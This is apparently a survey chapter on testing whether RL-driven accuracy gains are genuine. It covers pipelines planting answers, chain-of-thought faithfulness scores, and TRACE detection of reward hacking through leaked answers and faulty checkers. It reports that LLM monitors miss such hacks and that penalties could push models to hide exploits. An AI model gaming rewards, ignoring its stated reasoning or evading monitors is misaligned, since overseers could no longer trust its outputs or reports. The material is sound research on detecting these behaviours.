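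In the free run, the Decomposer's similarity rose from 0.23 to 0.55 around epochs 4 and 5, when planting surged, and then fell. With the penalty, it averaged about 0.07. The Reader's similarity fell much less, from 0.32 to 0.20. Cao and colleagues attribute the difference to how much legitimate learning remained in each pipeline once drift was gone.

They then defined a drift direction, the average change in the free run during the epochs of greatest drift (4 to 6 for the Decomposer and 2 to 6 for the Reader). Changes in the free runs aligned with this direction (+0.50 for the Decomposer and +0.22 for the Reader), while changes in the penalised runs hardly did (−0.06 and +0.006). Cao and colleagues read this as evidence that the penalty turned training away from drift instead of just weakening it.

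The drift direction, however, is the average of everything the module learned in those epochs, including any improvement in how the Decomposer chose sub-questions. A penalised run that had lost both the planting and that improvement would also show almost no alignment. The Decomposer's similarity of 0.07 is just as ambiguous, since a module that is learning very little would also change in no consistent direction.

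Part of the free run's alignment is built in as well, because the average includes that run's own changes. Even three unrelated changes of equal size would each have a cosine of about 0.58 with their average. A fairer comparison, which Cao and colleagues don't report, would take the drift direction from one free run and measure how well a free run with another seed aligns with it. If that alignment were also near zero, the result for the penalised run would mean little.

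Consistent movement in the weights isn't a sign of a shortcut. Zeng and colleagues compared their adapters with a simulation in which the optimizer, which turns gradients into weight changes, received only noise. They needed this baseline because optimizers carry part of each step into the next, which can make successive changes look alike. In three of four runs whose accuracy fell after peaking, one module's adapter kept its direction more than the simulation predicted. Success on the training problems also fell, so these adapters were moving consistently without increasing the reward.

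The evidence from the weights is therefore compatible with Cao and colleagues' account, but it can't separate the effect of less planting from the effect of less learning. A placebo penalty would be a more direct test, though it too is only a proposal. The researcher would train with a penalty of the same form and similar size, but tie it to a pair of prompts that differ in something irrelevant, such as politeness. If accuracy fell almost as far as with Role Anchor, much of the loss under Role Anchor would come from restricting the model rather than from blocking the shortcut.

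### Blocking the route only at test time

An evaluator can also block the shortcut after training. For the drifted Decomposer, a program could replace each planted name with the proper placeholder, turning "the population of Nepal" back into "the population of #1", and then rerun the Solver. Nobody has reported this test on Cao and colleagues' pipeline, but the filter on leaking plans in the *GRASP* study works on the same principle.

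Blocking planting at test time measures how much the finished pipeline relies on it, while blocking it during training measures how well the same training method can do when planting doesn't help. The two results can differ greatly. A Solver that spent ten epochs copying names may do badly on abstract sub-questions because they have become unfamiliar, even if a little retraining would fix the problem. But blocking at test time can't change what the Decomposer learned, so the main objection to the 86% figure doesn't apply to this test.

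The most informative design would combine the two by testing both the free run and the blocked run with the planted names left in and with them replaced. If the free run scored 55% with the names and 25% without them, almost all of its gain would depend on the planted names. If it still scored 40% without them, the training-time ablation would have missed a good deal of genuine learning.

Replacing a module is a variation on this idea. Fan and colleagues did something similar when they kept the image renderer fixed and swapped only the editing instructions. In the Decomposer pipeline, an evaluator could restore the pre-RL Decomposer while keeping the trained Solver, then do the reverse. This would show which module the gain depends on. But modules trained together can adapt to each other, so a competent replacement may fail only because its partner adapted to a different module.

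### Would one model have learned as much alone?

Another control tests whether the pipeline contributed to the gain. Zeng and colleagues trained three kinds of pipeline on mathematics and programming problems, using Qwen3 models of three sizes. In Voting, three voters answer a question and an aggregator picks one of their answers or combines them. In Orch-Workers, an orchestrator writes a plan, three workers attempt solutions and a synthesizer writes the final answer. In Eval-Opt, a generator answers and an evaluator can send the answer back for revision.

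For the control, they trained a single model to answer the same problems on its own, then put its adapter into every role of the untrained pipeline. The table gives accuracy on 1,412 mathematics problems for the largest model (4 billion parameters). The jointly trained pipelines in the table had a separate adapter for each type of role.

| Pipeline | Before RL | After joint RL | With the single model's adapter in every role |
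|---|---|---|---|
| Voting | 53.0% | 68.1% | 71.0% |
| Orch-Workers | 54.8% | 67.9% | 76.1% |
| Eval-Opt | 48.2% | 75.2% | 71.9% |

Joint training raised Voting by 15.1 points, but a model that had never trained in a pipeline did better in the same roles, so the gain doesn't show that the voters and the aggregator learned to work together. Only Eval-Opt beat its control, and that control still matched 88% of the gain (23.7 of 27.0 points).

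Zeng and colleagues also tested whether the shared reward was why the voters did worse than the single model. Under a shared reward, a voter can get credit for a wrong answer as long as the final answer is right. When they retrained the mid-sized Voting pipeline with each voter rewarded for its own answer, the voters still ended below the single model. The shared reward widened the gap late in training but didn't cause it.

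Eval-Opt's remaining advantage depended on a limit of 5,120 tokens per response. The evaluator mainly learned to send back answers that had been cut off, and the generator learned to complete them on the next turn. When Zeng and colleagues replaced the evaluator with a fixed rule that retried every cut-off answer, accuracy stayed within noise of the trained evaluator's at the two larger model sizes. At 4 billion parameters, the single model reached 73.3% when it could continue its own cut-off answers, and 76.3% with one response of up to 15,360 tokens, the same total as three turns.

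The evaluator mostly checks whether an answer is finished, which is not what a designer would want if its purpose was to find mathematical mistakes. The gain is still genuine for a designer who only wanted correct answers under a strict limit on each response.

These comparisons have limits. Zeng and colleagues trained each system once and chose each run's best checkpoint on the same problems used to report its accuracy. They treat differences under about 2 points as ties. The systems also generated different amounts of text, so the control doesn't hold the amount of computation constant.

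The control measures how much of the gain required joint training, but it can't show that the gain is genuine either, because a single model can also learn shortcuts. The equivalent control for Cao and colleagues' pipeline, also a proposal, would be to train the 7B model alone to answer the same questions from the same passages. If that model reached 55% or more, the drifted pipeline would have gained nothing beyond what ordinary question answering could provide.

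### Repairing one stage at a time

When several modules might be responsible, an evaluator can change them one by one. Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Decomposition Tax*, using pipelines that involve no RL. Each stage after the first normally sees only the previous stage's output, so it can't use any detail that an earlier stage left out. Bu and colleagues gave the original problem back to one stage at a time, or to all of the later stages, and measured how much accuracy recovered.

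In one of their pipelines, Stage 1 condenses the problem into a list of quantities and Stage 2 solves it from that list. They ran it with Google's gemma-3-12B on 200 problems from MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark. Restoring the original problem at every stage raised accuracy by 0.250. Restoring it only at Stage 2 raised accuracy by 0.235, while restoring it only at Stage 1 lowered accuracy by 0.025. Almost all of the lost accuracy therefore came from Stage 2 not having the original problem.

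The losses from the two single repairs add up to 0.210, which is less than the total of 0.250, so they don't divide it exactly between the stages. Sampling error may explain the difference, since a single comparison of this size is only accurate to about ±0.055. The 0.025 loss at Stage 1 could easily be noise too if taken alone, but it is more credible because the same repair lowered accuracy on all seven models tested.

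Bu and colleagues also tried to predict from the prompts alone which stages would benefit. They fixed their rule and its predictions before running two new pipelines. Four of the predictions could distinguish their rule from a simpler one, but three of those failed and the other couldn't be scored. Inspecting the prompts therefore couldn't replace changing one stage and measuring the result.

A longer prompt could have helped regardless of its content, so they tested a placebo on another benchmark, GSM-Hard. The placebo kept the problem's layout but left at most one of its words and replaced the rest with blanks. Accuracy fell by 0.010, 0.005 and 0.010 on three models, so the recovery on GSM-Hard came from the prompt's content. Role Anchor lacks this kind of check, and the placebo penalty proposed above would supply it.

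The order of repairs also matters. In *Re-Derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) planted a wrong intermediate result in the first of four stages. They then restored the problem to none, one, two or three of the later stages, starting with the one nearest the fault, and divided the pipeline's accuracy with the fault by its accuracy without it. For Qwen3-14B, this ratio rose from 0.368 when no later stage had the problem restored to 0.762 when one did, then fell to 0.692 when two or three did.

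The method partly explains why the later repairs seem useless or even harmful. Restoring a second stage raised accuracy with the fault from about 53% to 60%, but the ratio fell because accuracy without the fault rose more, from 70.0% to 86.7%. The share lost can also change when only the free gain in its denominator changes. The experiment always restored the stage nearest the fault first, so it doesn't show how much the later stages would have recovered if they had come first.

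The same dependence on order arises when RL finds two shortcuts. Suppose a pipeline can earn reward by planting answers or by exploiting a flaw in the checker, and either alone produces the full gain. Blocking only the planting doesn't lower accuracy, because the pipeline exploits the flaw instead, and blocking only the flaw doesn't lower it either. Each ablation gives a share lost of 0%, even though the whole gain comes from shortcuts and would disappear if both were blocked at once.

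## Does the model still use its written reasoning after RL?

A model trained with RLVR usually writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought or trace, before it answers. The trace becomes part of the model's input when it writes the answer, but the model might have given the same answer without it. If so, a reader can learn little from the trace about how RL raised accuracy.

The usual test is truncation. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, cut traces after each sentence, starting from an empty trace, and counted how often the model gave the same answer from the partial trace as from the full one. If the answer stays the same with most of the trace missing, the missing part probably had little influence. *LIFT* (2025) compares the answer's log-probability before and after the cut, which also detects when the model becomes less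 confident but doesn't change its answer.

### Causal Importance of Reasoning

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, turned truncation into a score that they could track during RL. They call it Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR). For a trace of T tokens,

CIR = the average, over k = 1 to T, of JS(p_k, p_T)

where p_k is the probability that the model gives to its own final answer after the first k tokens of the trace, and p_T is that probability after the whole trace. JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Here each distribution has only two outcomes, the final answer and anything else, so

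JS(p, q) = H((p + q)/2) − (H(p) + H(q))/2

with H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). The divergence is 0 when the two probabilities are equal and 1 when one is 0 and the other is 1.

The table shows two invented traces of five tokens each. Both end with the model assigning 90% probability to its answer, but in one the probability is nearly that high from the start.

| Tokens kept | Early: probability of final answer | Early: divergence | Late: probability of final answer | Late: divergence |
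|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.014 | 0.1 | 0.531 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.531 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.531 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.147 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| CIR (average) | | 0.003 | | 0.348 |

Natural logarithms would shrink both scores by the same factor, 0.69.

A CIR near 0 means that the model had settled on its answer early in the trace, usually from the question alone. However, the average starts after the first token, not with an empty trace, so a trace that opens with the answer also scores near 0, even if the model only found the answer by writing that token. A high CIR doesn't guarantee good reasoning, because the score uses whatever answer the model gave. Bad arithmetic that leads to a wrong answer can score as high as good arithmetic.

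### Sufficiency of Reasoning

A trace can influence the answer and still be useless to a reader, for instance if it leaves out the key steps. Yu and colleagues therefore added a second measure, Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR). They delete the final answer from the trace wherever it appears word for word, then have another model, OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, follow the remaining reasoning to an answer, once with the question and once without it. SR is 1 if the two answers agree and 0 if they don't. A trace that contains only "subtract, then divide" would probably score 0, because without the question there are no numbers to subtract.

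Yu and colleagues describe SR as permissive, since a trace can pass with some steps missing. Their formula, as written, would also count two replies of "no answer found" as agreement. The choice of second model seems to matter little. When they rescored the traces with gpt-4.1-mini, the changes in SR had a correlation of 0.97 with the original changes.

### Forty tasks before and after RL

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a library of automatically checked puzzles and exercises. The tasks included geometry, equations, small Sudoku grids and matrix rotation. They chose tasks the model could already solve some of the time, and used 20,000 training examples for each.

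CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and SR fell on 17. On 18 tasks, CIR ended below 0.1. RL therefore had no consistent effect on whether the model used its reasoning. On matrix manipulation, for example, accuracy could improve while the trace shrank to a list of operations to perform, without the intermediate matrices.

Tasks with higher CIR before RL tended to have higher CIR afterwards (rank correlation 0.40), and the relationship was stronger for SR (0.62). As with planted answers, training can reinforce useful reasoning only if some rollouts already contain it.

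The gain in accuracy had a correlation of 0.17 with the change in CIR, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and 0.57 with the change in SR. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 points. SR fell on 63% of the tasks with smaller gains.

The 50-point figure describes these 40 tasks and shouldn't be treated as a general threshold. When Yu and colleagues trained on the hardest level of the MATH benchmark, accuracy rose by 45 points, from 0.11 to 0.56, and both measures still went up (CIR from 0.23 to 0.51, SR from 0.23 to 0.42). One trace they print from the end of that run also illustrates how little the two measures reflect whether the steps are sound. It gives the correct area of a square region, 4.5, but gets there by computing the area of a triangle.

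Results for other models were similar overall. With the 1.5B version of Qwen2.5, most tasks ended with low scores, but accuracy gains correlated with gains in CIR (0.59) and SR (0.45). With the 7B version, neither correlation was significant, though more tasks ended with higher SR. In the most extreme case, Llama 3.2-3B's trace after RL for futoshiki, a number-placement puzzle, was just "reasoning process here", the placeholder text from the prompt.

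GRPO's bias towards short correct rollouts may be one cause of the uninformative traces. But when Yu and colleagues switched to Dr. GRPO, which removes that bias, the traces on five tasks were about as uninformative as before.

### Training the model to answer directly

If the model isn't using its trace, it should learn the task about as well without one. Yu and colleagues tested this by repeating RL with a prompt that ended with the answer's opening marker, so the model had to answer immediately without reasoning first. They kept the rest of the training the same.

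They then compared the final accuracy of the reasoning model and the direct-answer model. On tasks where CIR and SR both ended below 0.15, the direct-answer model was more accurate by an average of 5.3 percentage points. On tasks where either measure ended high, the reasoning model was more accurate by 18 points.

This result makes the truncation scores more credible. A model forced to answer from a partial trace might not behave as it normally does. The direct-answer model never receives a truncated trace, yet the two methods agree on which tasks depend on written reasoning.

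Neither result would be enough alone. A direct-answer model may solve a task in its own way, so its success doesn't prove that the reasoning model ignored its trace. Low CIR in the reasoning model provides the evidence that it did.

The ablation also works only if the direct-answer model doesn't reason in writing. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) describes how this condition can fail with Qwen3-8B, which has separate thinking and no-thinking modes. RL in the no-thinking mode moved the model towards its thinking mode. When the researchers scaled up the weight change from RL, accuracy came close to the thinking mode's, and the model began to write the marker that closes a thinking block, even though it had never opened one. An evaluator who runs a direct-answer ablation should therefore read some of the outputs to check that the model isn't reasoning in its answers.

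Results from other direct-answer experiments also depended on the task. In *GenCLS++* (2025), which trained models to classify text, including a written rationale didn't seem to improve performance. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026) trained models on theory of mind, which involves working out what other people believe. Training without reasoning raised accuracy, but by less than training with it.

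### Is unused reasoning a shortcut?

A model doesn't necessarily use its written reasoning after RL. Language models do a lot of computation before they write anything, and for some tasks that may be enough. If a model can rotate a small matrix without writing down the steps, someone who only wanted the rotated matrix has no reason to call the gain false. Yu and colleagues call what the model learned on matrix manipulation "shortcuts" because it skipped the explicit steps. Whether that is fair depends on whether the task was meant to exercise step-by-step work.

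Low CIR could also mean that the model is guessing, which would be worse than silent computation. If the puzzle generator produces some answers more often than others, a model could learn to guess the common ones, and it would also settle on its answer early. The direct-answer model could learn the same guesses, so that ablation can't distinguish guessing from silent computation. Larger puzzles, or a test set with the answers rebalanced, would be more informative.

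CIR could fall because the model has improved, since RL makes tasks easier for the model and a model seems to rely less on its written reasoning when a task is easy for it. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) altered one intermediate step of a trace, deleted everything after it and had a Gemma model continue. Changes to the wording on grade-school word problems carried through only 6.5% of the time, while changes to the numbers in harder multistep arithmetic carried through 64.5% of the time. The two cases also differ in the type of change, but Jia and Mu tested the other two combinations and attribute 98.8% of the explained variation to difficulty, meaning how hard the task is for the model in question.

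A model that settles on an answer early doesn't necessarily mislead the reader, because its trace may state the answer early too. The trace is misleading when it appears to weigh options long after the model has settled. In *Drop the Act*, Parekh and Goyal (2026) define the commitment point as the earliest point at which the trace can be cut off and the model can still give the correct answer, and they note that a long restatement may follow a valid proof. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) compared how often models commit early with how closely the timing of that commitment matches the point where the trace reaches the answer. The two were almost uncorrelated (0.048) across 56 combinations of model and benchmark.

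### What a few worked examples change

A model may also fail to use its reasoning because it can't yet write good steps, even though good steps would help. Yu and colleagues tested this on eight tasks where both measures had ended near zero, including matrix rotation, small Sudoku grids and counting the 1s in a binary number. Before RL, they fine-tuned the model on reasoning written by a stronger model, OpenAI's o3-mini, leaving out the final answer field. The values below are approximate averages at the end of RL.

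| Expert traces used for SFT | CIR | SR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy without SFT levelled off at about 0.3. With the larger sets of traces, it reached roughly 0.5 to 0.63.

So written steps could help on these tasks, but RL alone had found a way of answering without them, and that method stopped improving at a fairly low accuracy. The direct-answer ablation could not have revealed this, because it compares two models that both lack good traces. It measures whether reasoning contributed to the gain that RL produced, not whether a larger gain was possible.

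The traces came from o3-mini, a stronger model, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the traces supplied a strategy as well as a format. Some of the extra accuracy is therefore better attributed to what the model learned from o3-mini than to RL bringing out an ability it already had.

### Rewarding the use of reasoning

Yu and colleagues also tried adding CIR or SR to the outcome reward instead of using expert traces. To save computation, they estimated CIR from cuts at every tenth of the trace. Training on either measure generally raised both, and final accuracy was close to that of ordinary RLVR, which improved faster at first. Three further runs with the CIR reward gave similar results. On tasks where the model initially got almost no answers right, the extra rewards didn't reliably improve accuracy.

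A trace can score well on SR just by repeating the question, because that gives the second model everything it needs. Yu and colleagues therefore rescored the traces with SR−, a stricter version that also removes any paraphrase of the question. The gains remained, so the model hadn't simply learned to copy the question.

The rewarded traces contained more concrete steps and more calculations, but some of the calculations were wrong. In one trace, the CIR-trained model converts the hexadecimal number 0x2 to 8 in decimal instead of 2, so it shifts a number by eight places. CIR can reward this trace because the answer depends on the mistake.

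*CRoS* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), by a separate team, reports worse results from the CIR reward. The team trained Gemma-3-4B on two ReasoningGym tasks and tested it on five others. With the CIR reward, traces averaged 316 tokens, compared with 1,890 under the ordinary outcome reward, and the share of informative steps fell from 52% to 31%. Accuracy on the unseen tasks was 34.2%, below both the outcome-trained model (41.8%) and the model before RL (37.0%). The SR reward did better, at 43.8%.

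The two studies conflict less than they seem to. On the tasks used for training, the CIR reward lowered the accuracy of Yu, Chen and colleagues' model by only 2 points, which is close to the "similar accuracy" in the earlier study. The large drop was on new tasks. The studies also used different models, and Yu, Chen and colleagues gave the extra reward only to correct responses.

Yu, Chen and colleagues blame truncation. Cutting a trace removes information, and a model can make its answer sensitive to the cut by writing so little useful reasoning that the answer is close to a guess. Their alternative, CRoS, keeps every step but shuffles the order, then scores the trace by how much this lowers the answer's log-probability under a frozen copy of the pre-RL model. With this reward, the traces stayed long (1,762 tokens) and accuracy on the unseen tasks reached 46.8%.

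They also planted hints in the questions and checked how often the trace mentioned a hint that had changed the answer. The rate was 18.8% after ordinary RL, 10.7% with the CIR reward and 34.0% with CRoS. However, the CRoS model was more sycophantic than the outcome-trained model and less likely to decline unanswerable questions. Shuffling can also underestimate how much a model uses its reasoning. If a solution consists of several independent calculations, their order hardly matters, so the score will be low even if the model uses all of them.

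It isn't yet clear how well such rewards combine with the reward for correct answers. In *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*, Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026) rewarded traces that other models could continue to the same answer, a similar idea to SR. When they simply added this reward to a correctness reward, the two seemed to cancel out and the model learned little.

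### Early answers as a sign of reward hacking

Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, use truncation to look for shortcuts directly. They assume that exploiting a loophole takes less reasoning than solving the problem. Their method, TRACE, cuts the model's reasoning trace at several percentages of its length, forces an answer at each cut and records the average reward. For mathematics, they sample five answers per cut. The TRACE score is the area under the curve of reward against the share of the trace kept, so a high score means the model could have earned its reward early in the trace.

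If the final answer is the only one that earns reward in the two invented traces above, the average reward over the five cuts is 0.88 for the early trace and 0.34 for the late one. TRACE therefore tends to be high when CIR is low, but both can be high because CIR follows the probability of one particular answer, while TRACE counts any answer that earns reward. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues used a faulty checker that accepted every negative number. The trained model gave negative answers at every cut, so its TRACE score was high. If the number changed from cut to cut, CIR could also be high, which would make the trace look useful.

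They planted two types of loophole. Some leaked the answer in the prompt, for example by disguising it as the problem's number. Others were faults in the checker, such as accepting any program that contained the word "else". To find out which responses depended on a leaked answer, they replaced it with a wrong one and checked whether the model then failed. For the faulty checkers, they regraded the responses with a correct checker. Both tests are test-time ablations of the kind described earlier, applied to single responses.

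Wang and colleagues then checked whether TRACE could identify the same responses without access to those tests. TRACE flagged a response as a hack if it scored above the model's average before RL. They compared it with a monitor, a larger language model that read the full trace and judged whether the trace was honest. They report F1, which combines the share of flagged responses that were hacks with the share of hacks that were flagged, and has a maximum of 1.

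For Qwen2.5-3B trained on mathematics with leaked answers, TRACE reached an F1 of nearly 1.0 and the monitor about 0.7. On programming problems with leaked solutions, TRACE reached 0.6 and the monitor scored below 0.1. TRACE also exceeded 0.8 when only part of the mathematics data had a loophole, which is probably closer to how loopholes occur by accident.

The monitor struggled because many of the traces looked reasonable. Some contained an ordinary solution with a minus sign added at the end. In another trace, for a problem about a chess knight that earns carrots, the model calculates a profit of 2 but then answers 0, the number planted at the start of the prompt. A monitor might mistake this for a careless error.

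TRACE can also help find previously unknown loopholes. Wang and colleagues sorted responses into two groups by TRACE score alone and asked a language model how the groups differed. The model correctly identified the leaked problem numbers.

All of these loopholes were artificial and easy to exploit, which favors TRACE. When Wang and colleagues disguised a leaked answer as a calculation (12 became 3×3+3), the model took longer to learn to use it but eventually did. Hints that need more work should be harder for TRACE to detect, because the model has to do some of that work in the trace, but they are easier for a monitor, which can read the calculation, so the two methods complement each other. TRACE works by truncating the reasoning, so Wang and colleagues had to leave out one 1.5B model that had stopped writing any.

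False alarms are a bigger concern for judging accuracy gains. Wang and colleagues accept that TRACE isn't suited to tasks that a model can solve or guess without written steps, and that the score would be inflated if a model habitually kept writing after finding the answer. Yu and colleagues' results suggest that such tasks are common. After RL, their model settled on its answer earlier on about half of their tasks, although nobody had planted a loophole. A threshold set before RL would probably flag many of its responses to those tasks. False alarms seem less likely in mathematics. When Wang and colleagues trained a model with GRPO on mathematics without a loophole, its TRACE score fell, which is consistent with the rise in CIR on the hardest MATH problems. A high score is best used to choose which responses to examine, and removing the suspected loophole can then show whether they depended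 on it.

Wang and colleagues expect that penalising high TRACE scores during training would teach the model to exploit the loophole only at the end of a full trace, though they haven't tested this. The CIR reward creates a similar incentive to settle on an answer late, and in Yu, Chen and colleagues' experiment the model responded by writing shorter, emptier traces.

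## Are correct answers reached by sound steps?

Truncation tests show whether an answer depends on the written steps, but a correct answer can depend on wrong steps, as in Yu and colleagues' trace about the square region. These solutions still count as correct when accuracy is measured, so finding out how common they are requires checking the steps.

### Two mistakes that cancel

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) includes an example from AIME 2024, a US school mathematics competition. The corners of a rhombus ABCD lie on the hyperbola x²/20 − y²/24 = 1, and its diagonals cross at the origin. The task is to find the greatest number that is less than BD² for every such rhombus.

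For a sound solution, let m be the slope of BD. The equation of the hyperbola then gives

BD² = 480(1 + m²)/(6 − 5m²)

The other diagonal is perpendicular to BD and meets the hyperbola only if m² is greater than 5/6. As m² falls towards 5/6, BD² falls towards 480 without reaching it, so the answer is 480.

Qwen2.5-32B, a base model, also answered 480. It claimed that the rhombus must be a square because its diagonals are perpendicular and bisect each other, which is true of every rhombus. It then called the diagonal's length a and used (a/2, a/2) as a point on the hyperbola. The corners are a/2 from the origin, but that point is a/√2 away. The first mistake alone would have given 960, and the second halved that to 480.

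This solution receives full reward. If the other 15 rollouts in its group of 16 are wrong, its advantage under GRPO is about +3.87, and training reinforces the whole solution, including the claim that a rhombus is a square.

### Why outcome rewards may still favour sound steps

Treating a rhombus as a square usually leads to a wrong answer. Wen and colleagues generalise this point into an argument that outcome rewards favour sound reasoning on average. Let p be the share of rollouts whose reasoning is accurate and complete, α the chance that such a rollout ends in the right answer, and β the same chance for a flawed rollout. They assume that α is greater than β, that the group is large enough for its statistics to be stable, and that its rewards aren't all equal. If σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, the average advantages under GRPO are

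sound rollouts: (1 − p)(α − β)/σ

flawed rollouts: −p(α − β)/σ

If sound reasoning is more likely than flawed reasoning to reach the correct answer, sound rollouts have a positive average advantage and flawed ones a negative one, so training should make sound reasoning more common. For example, suppose 30% of rollouts are sound, and 80% of those reach the correct answer, compared with 10% of flawed ones. The average advantage, measured in standard deviations of reward, is then +1.06 for sound rollouts and −0.45 for flawed ones.

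However, a flawed rollout that reaches the right answer gets +1.49, the same as a sound one. The average for flawed rollouts is negative only because most of them fail. The argument treats all flawed reasoning as one class, so it doesn't rule out that a particular flawed method could spread if it works often enough. In this example, a flawed method that is right half the time averages +0.41, and training would reinforce it at least until overall accuracy passed 50%.

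The main assumption, that α is greater than β, can also be false. When the prompt leaks the answer, copying it can be right more often than reasoning. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that training can reinforce a base model's biases when these happen to produce right answers. Their theorem also covers only the training problems, so experiments have to test whether sounder reasoning carries over to new ones.

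### Counting only sound solutions

For that experiment, they defined a stricter version of pass@k called CoT-Pass@K, where CoT stands for chain of thought. An attempt counts only if its final answer is correct and a judge model accepts its reasoning. With D such attempts among n,

CoT-Pass@K = 1 − C(n − D, K)/C(n, K)

In an earlier example, a model got 3 of 10 attempts right, which gave a pass@5 of 0.92. If the judge accepts the reasoning in only one of the three, CoT-Pass@5 is 0.50.

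The judge was an 8-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek. Wen and colleagues prompted it to go through each solution step by step, list any calculation, logical or conceptual errors and any omissions, and then give a yes or no verdict. They ran it three times on each solution and combined the verdicts under three voting rules. The table shows how the rules would behave if the judge's errors were independent and it were wrong on 20% of single checks, a figure invented for illustration.

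| Rule | Verdicts needed to accept | Flawed chains accepted | Sound chains rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any-correct | At least one of three | 49% | 1% |
| Majority-correct | At least two of three | 10% | 10% |
| All-correct | All three | 1% | 49% |

Real errors are unlikely to be independent, because the same model checks the same text each time. If it consistently misses a certain kind of gap, three checks are no better than one at catching it.

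Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, which other researchers had trained from it with RL. On AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, the RL-trained model had the higher CoT-Pass@K at every K up to 1,024. The 2025 result is stronger evidence because those problems came out after the base model's training cutoff. The difference was less clear on two easier sets, MATH-500 and AMC23, because the base model soon found sound solutions too as K increased. The RL-trained model showed no improvement on Minerva, which contains many physics problems with free-form answers, whereas the RL run used only mathematics problems with integer answers.

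They also repeated the RL run and found that the share of right answers that had sound reasoning rose from the first steps and kept rising. After 180 steps, the model got most of the easier training questions right on nearly every attempt, but a substantial fraction of those answers still had flawed reasoning.

Mistaken acceptances by the judge matter more as K grows, since one is enough to count a problem as solved. If a model reaches the right answer by flawed reasoning in 50 of 1,024 attempts, and the judge wrongly accepts 1% of such solutions, the chance that it accepts at least one is about 40%. These errors would probably help the base model more, because more of its right answers come from flawed reasoning, so they can't easily explain the RL-trained model's lead. An overly strict judge could explain part of that lead, since the prompt counts missing steps as errors and the base model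 may lose credit for terse but valid solutions. Wen and colleagues checked some of the hardest cases by hand and found the judge fairly reliable, though not infallible.

### A check by hand

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) mainly studied whether RL adds new ability. To check whether a base model's rare successes were lucky guesses, they took the problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, that a model solved at least once but in fewer than 5% of attempts, and read every solution with a right answer. The base model and the RL-trained model each had 25 such problems. The base model reached the answer by valid reasoning at least once on 24 of its 25, and the RL-trained model on 23 of its 25. On AIME 2024, the figures were 5 of 6 for the base model, leaving out one ambiguous case, and 4 of 6 for the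 RL-trained model.

So luck alone explains few of the base model's rare successes on GSM8K. But the check can't show which model reasons soundly more often, because a problem passes if the model produces one valid solution, even if most of its other correct answers come from flawed reasoning.

The result is therefore consistent with a rising share of sound solutions during RL, but harder to reconcile with Wen and colleagues' view that flawed solutions account for much of a base model's success over many attempts. Their evidence comes mainly from AIME, where the hand check covered only six or seven problems per model.

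### How often is a right answer flawed?

In *Beyond Correctness*, Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025) had Anthropic's Claude examine 2,000 samples from Qwen2.5-Math-7B before RL. Claude found flawed reasoning in 26.28% of the correct responses. In one of the paper's training examples, the task is to find a counterfeit among coins of 1, 2, 3 and 5 grams in as few weighings as possible. The solution gives the correct answer, two weighings, but it begins by weighing the two lightest coins against the two heaviest, which would tip the scale even if every coin were genuine.

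After outcome-only RL, Claude found flaws in just 8% of the correct test responses. Average accuracy on five benchmarks rose from 23.4% to 49.9% in the same run. If both flaw rates applied to those benchmarks, right answers with sound reasoning would have risen from about 17% to 46%, a gain of 29 points, which is slightly more than the gain in accuracy. This estimate is rough because the two rates come from different samples, but it suggests that flawed reasoning can be common among right answers without explaining the improvement.

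In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), four annotators read solutions with correct answers from a Qwen3-4B model after outcome-only RL and sorted the flaws in them into six types.

| Type | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected precondition | Divides by x without checking that x isn't 0 | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancels the 6s in 16/64 and gets 1/4 | 22 |
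| Overgeneralisation | Tests n = 1, 2 and 3, then concludes that a rule always holds | 21 |
| Miracle step | Writes the correct x = 1003 after confused steps, with no derivation | 21 |
| Unverified assumption | Assumes that a triangle is equilateral, which happens to be the relevant case | 18 |
| Irrelevant error | Finds x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |

Neglected preconditions, overgeneralisations and unverified assumptions make up 73 of the 131 cases. In these, the model relied on something true that it hadn't proved. That might be reasonable when only a numerical answer is required, but a mathematician reviewing a proof would reject it.

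Miracle steps are more suspicious because the answer doesn't seem to come from the written reasoning. To look for its source, Mang and colleagues made the model answer without reasoning and collected its 64 most likely answers. These included the correct answer for 83% of the problems with miracle steps and 63% of those with other flaws. They conclude that the model had probably memorised some answers during earlier training. However, their test can't distinguish a memorised answer from one the model computed without writing out the steps, and the 20-point difference is weak evidence because the table includes only 21 miracle steps.

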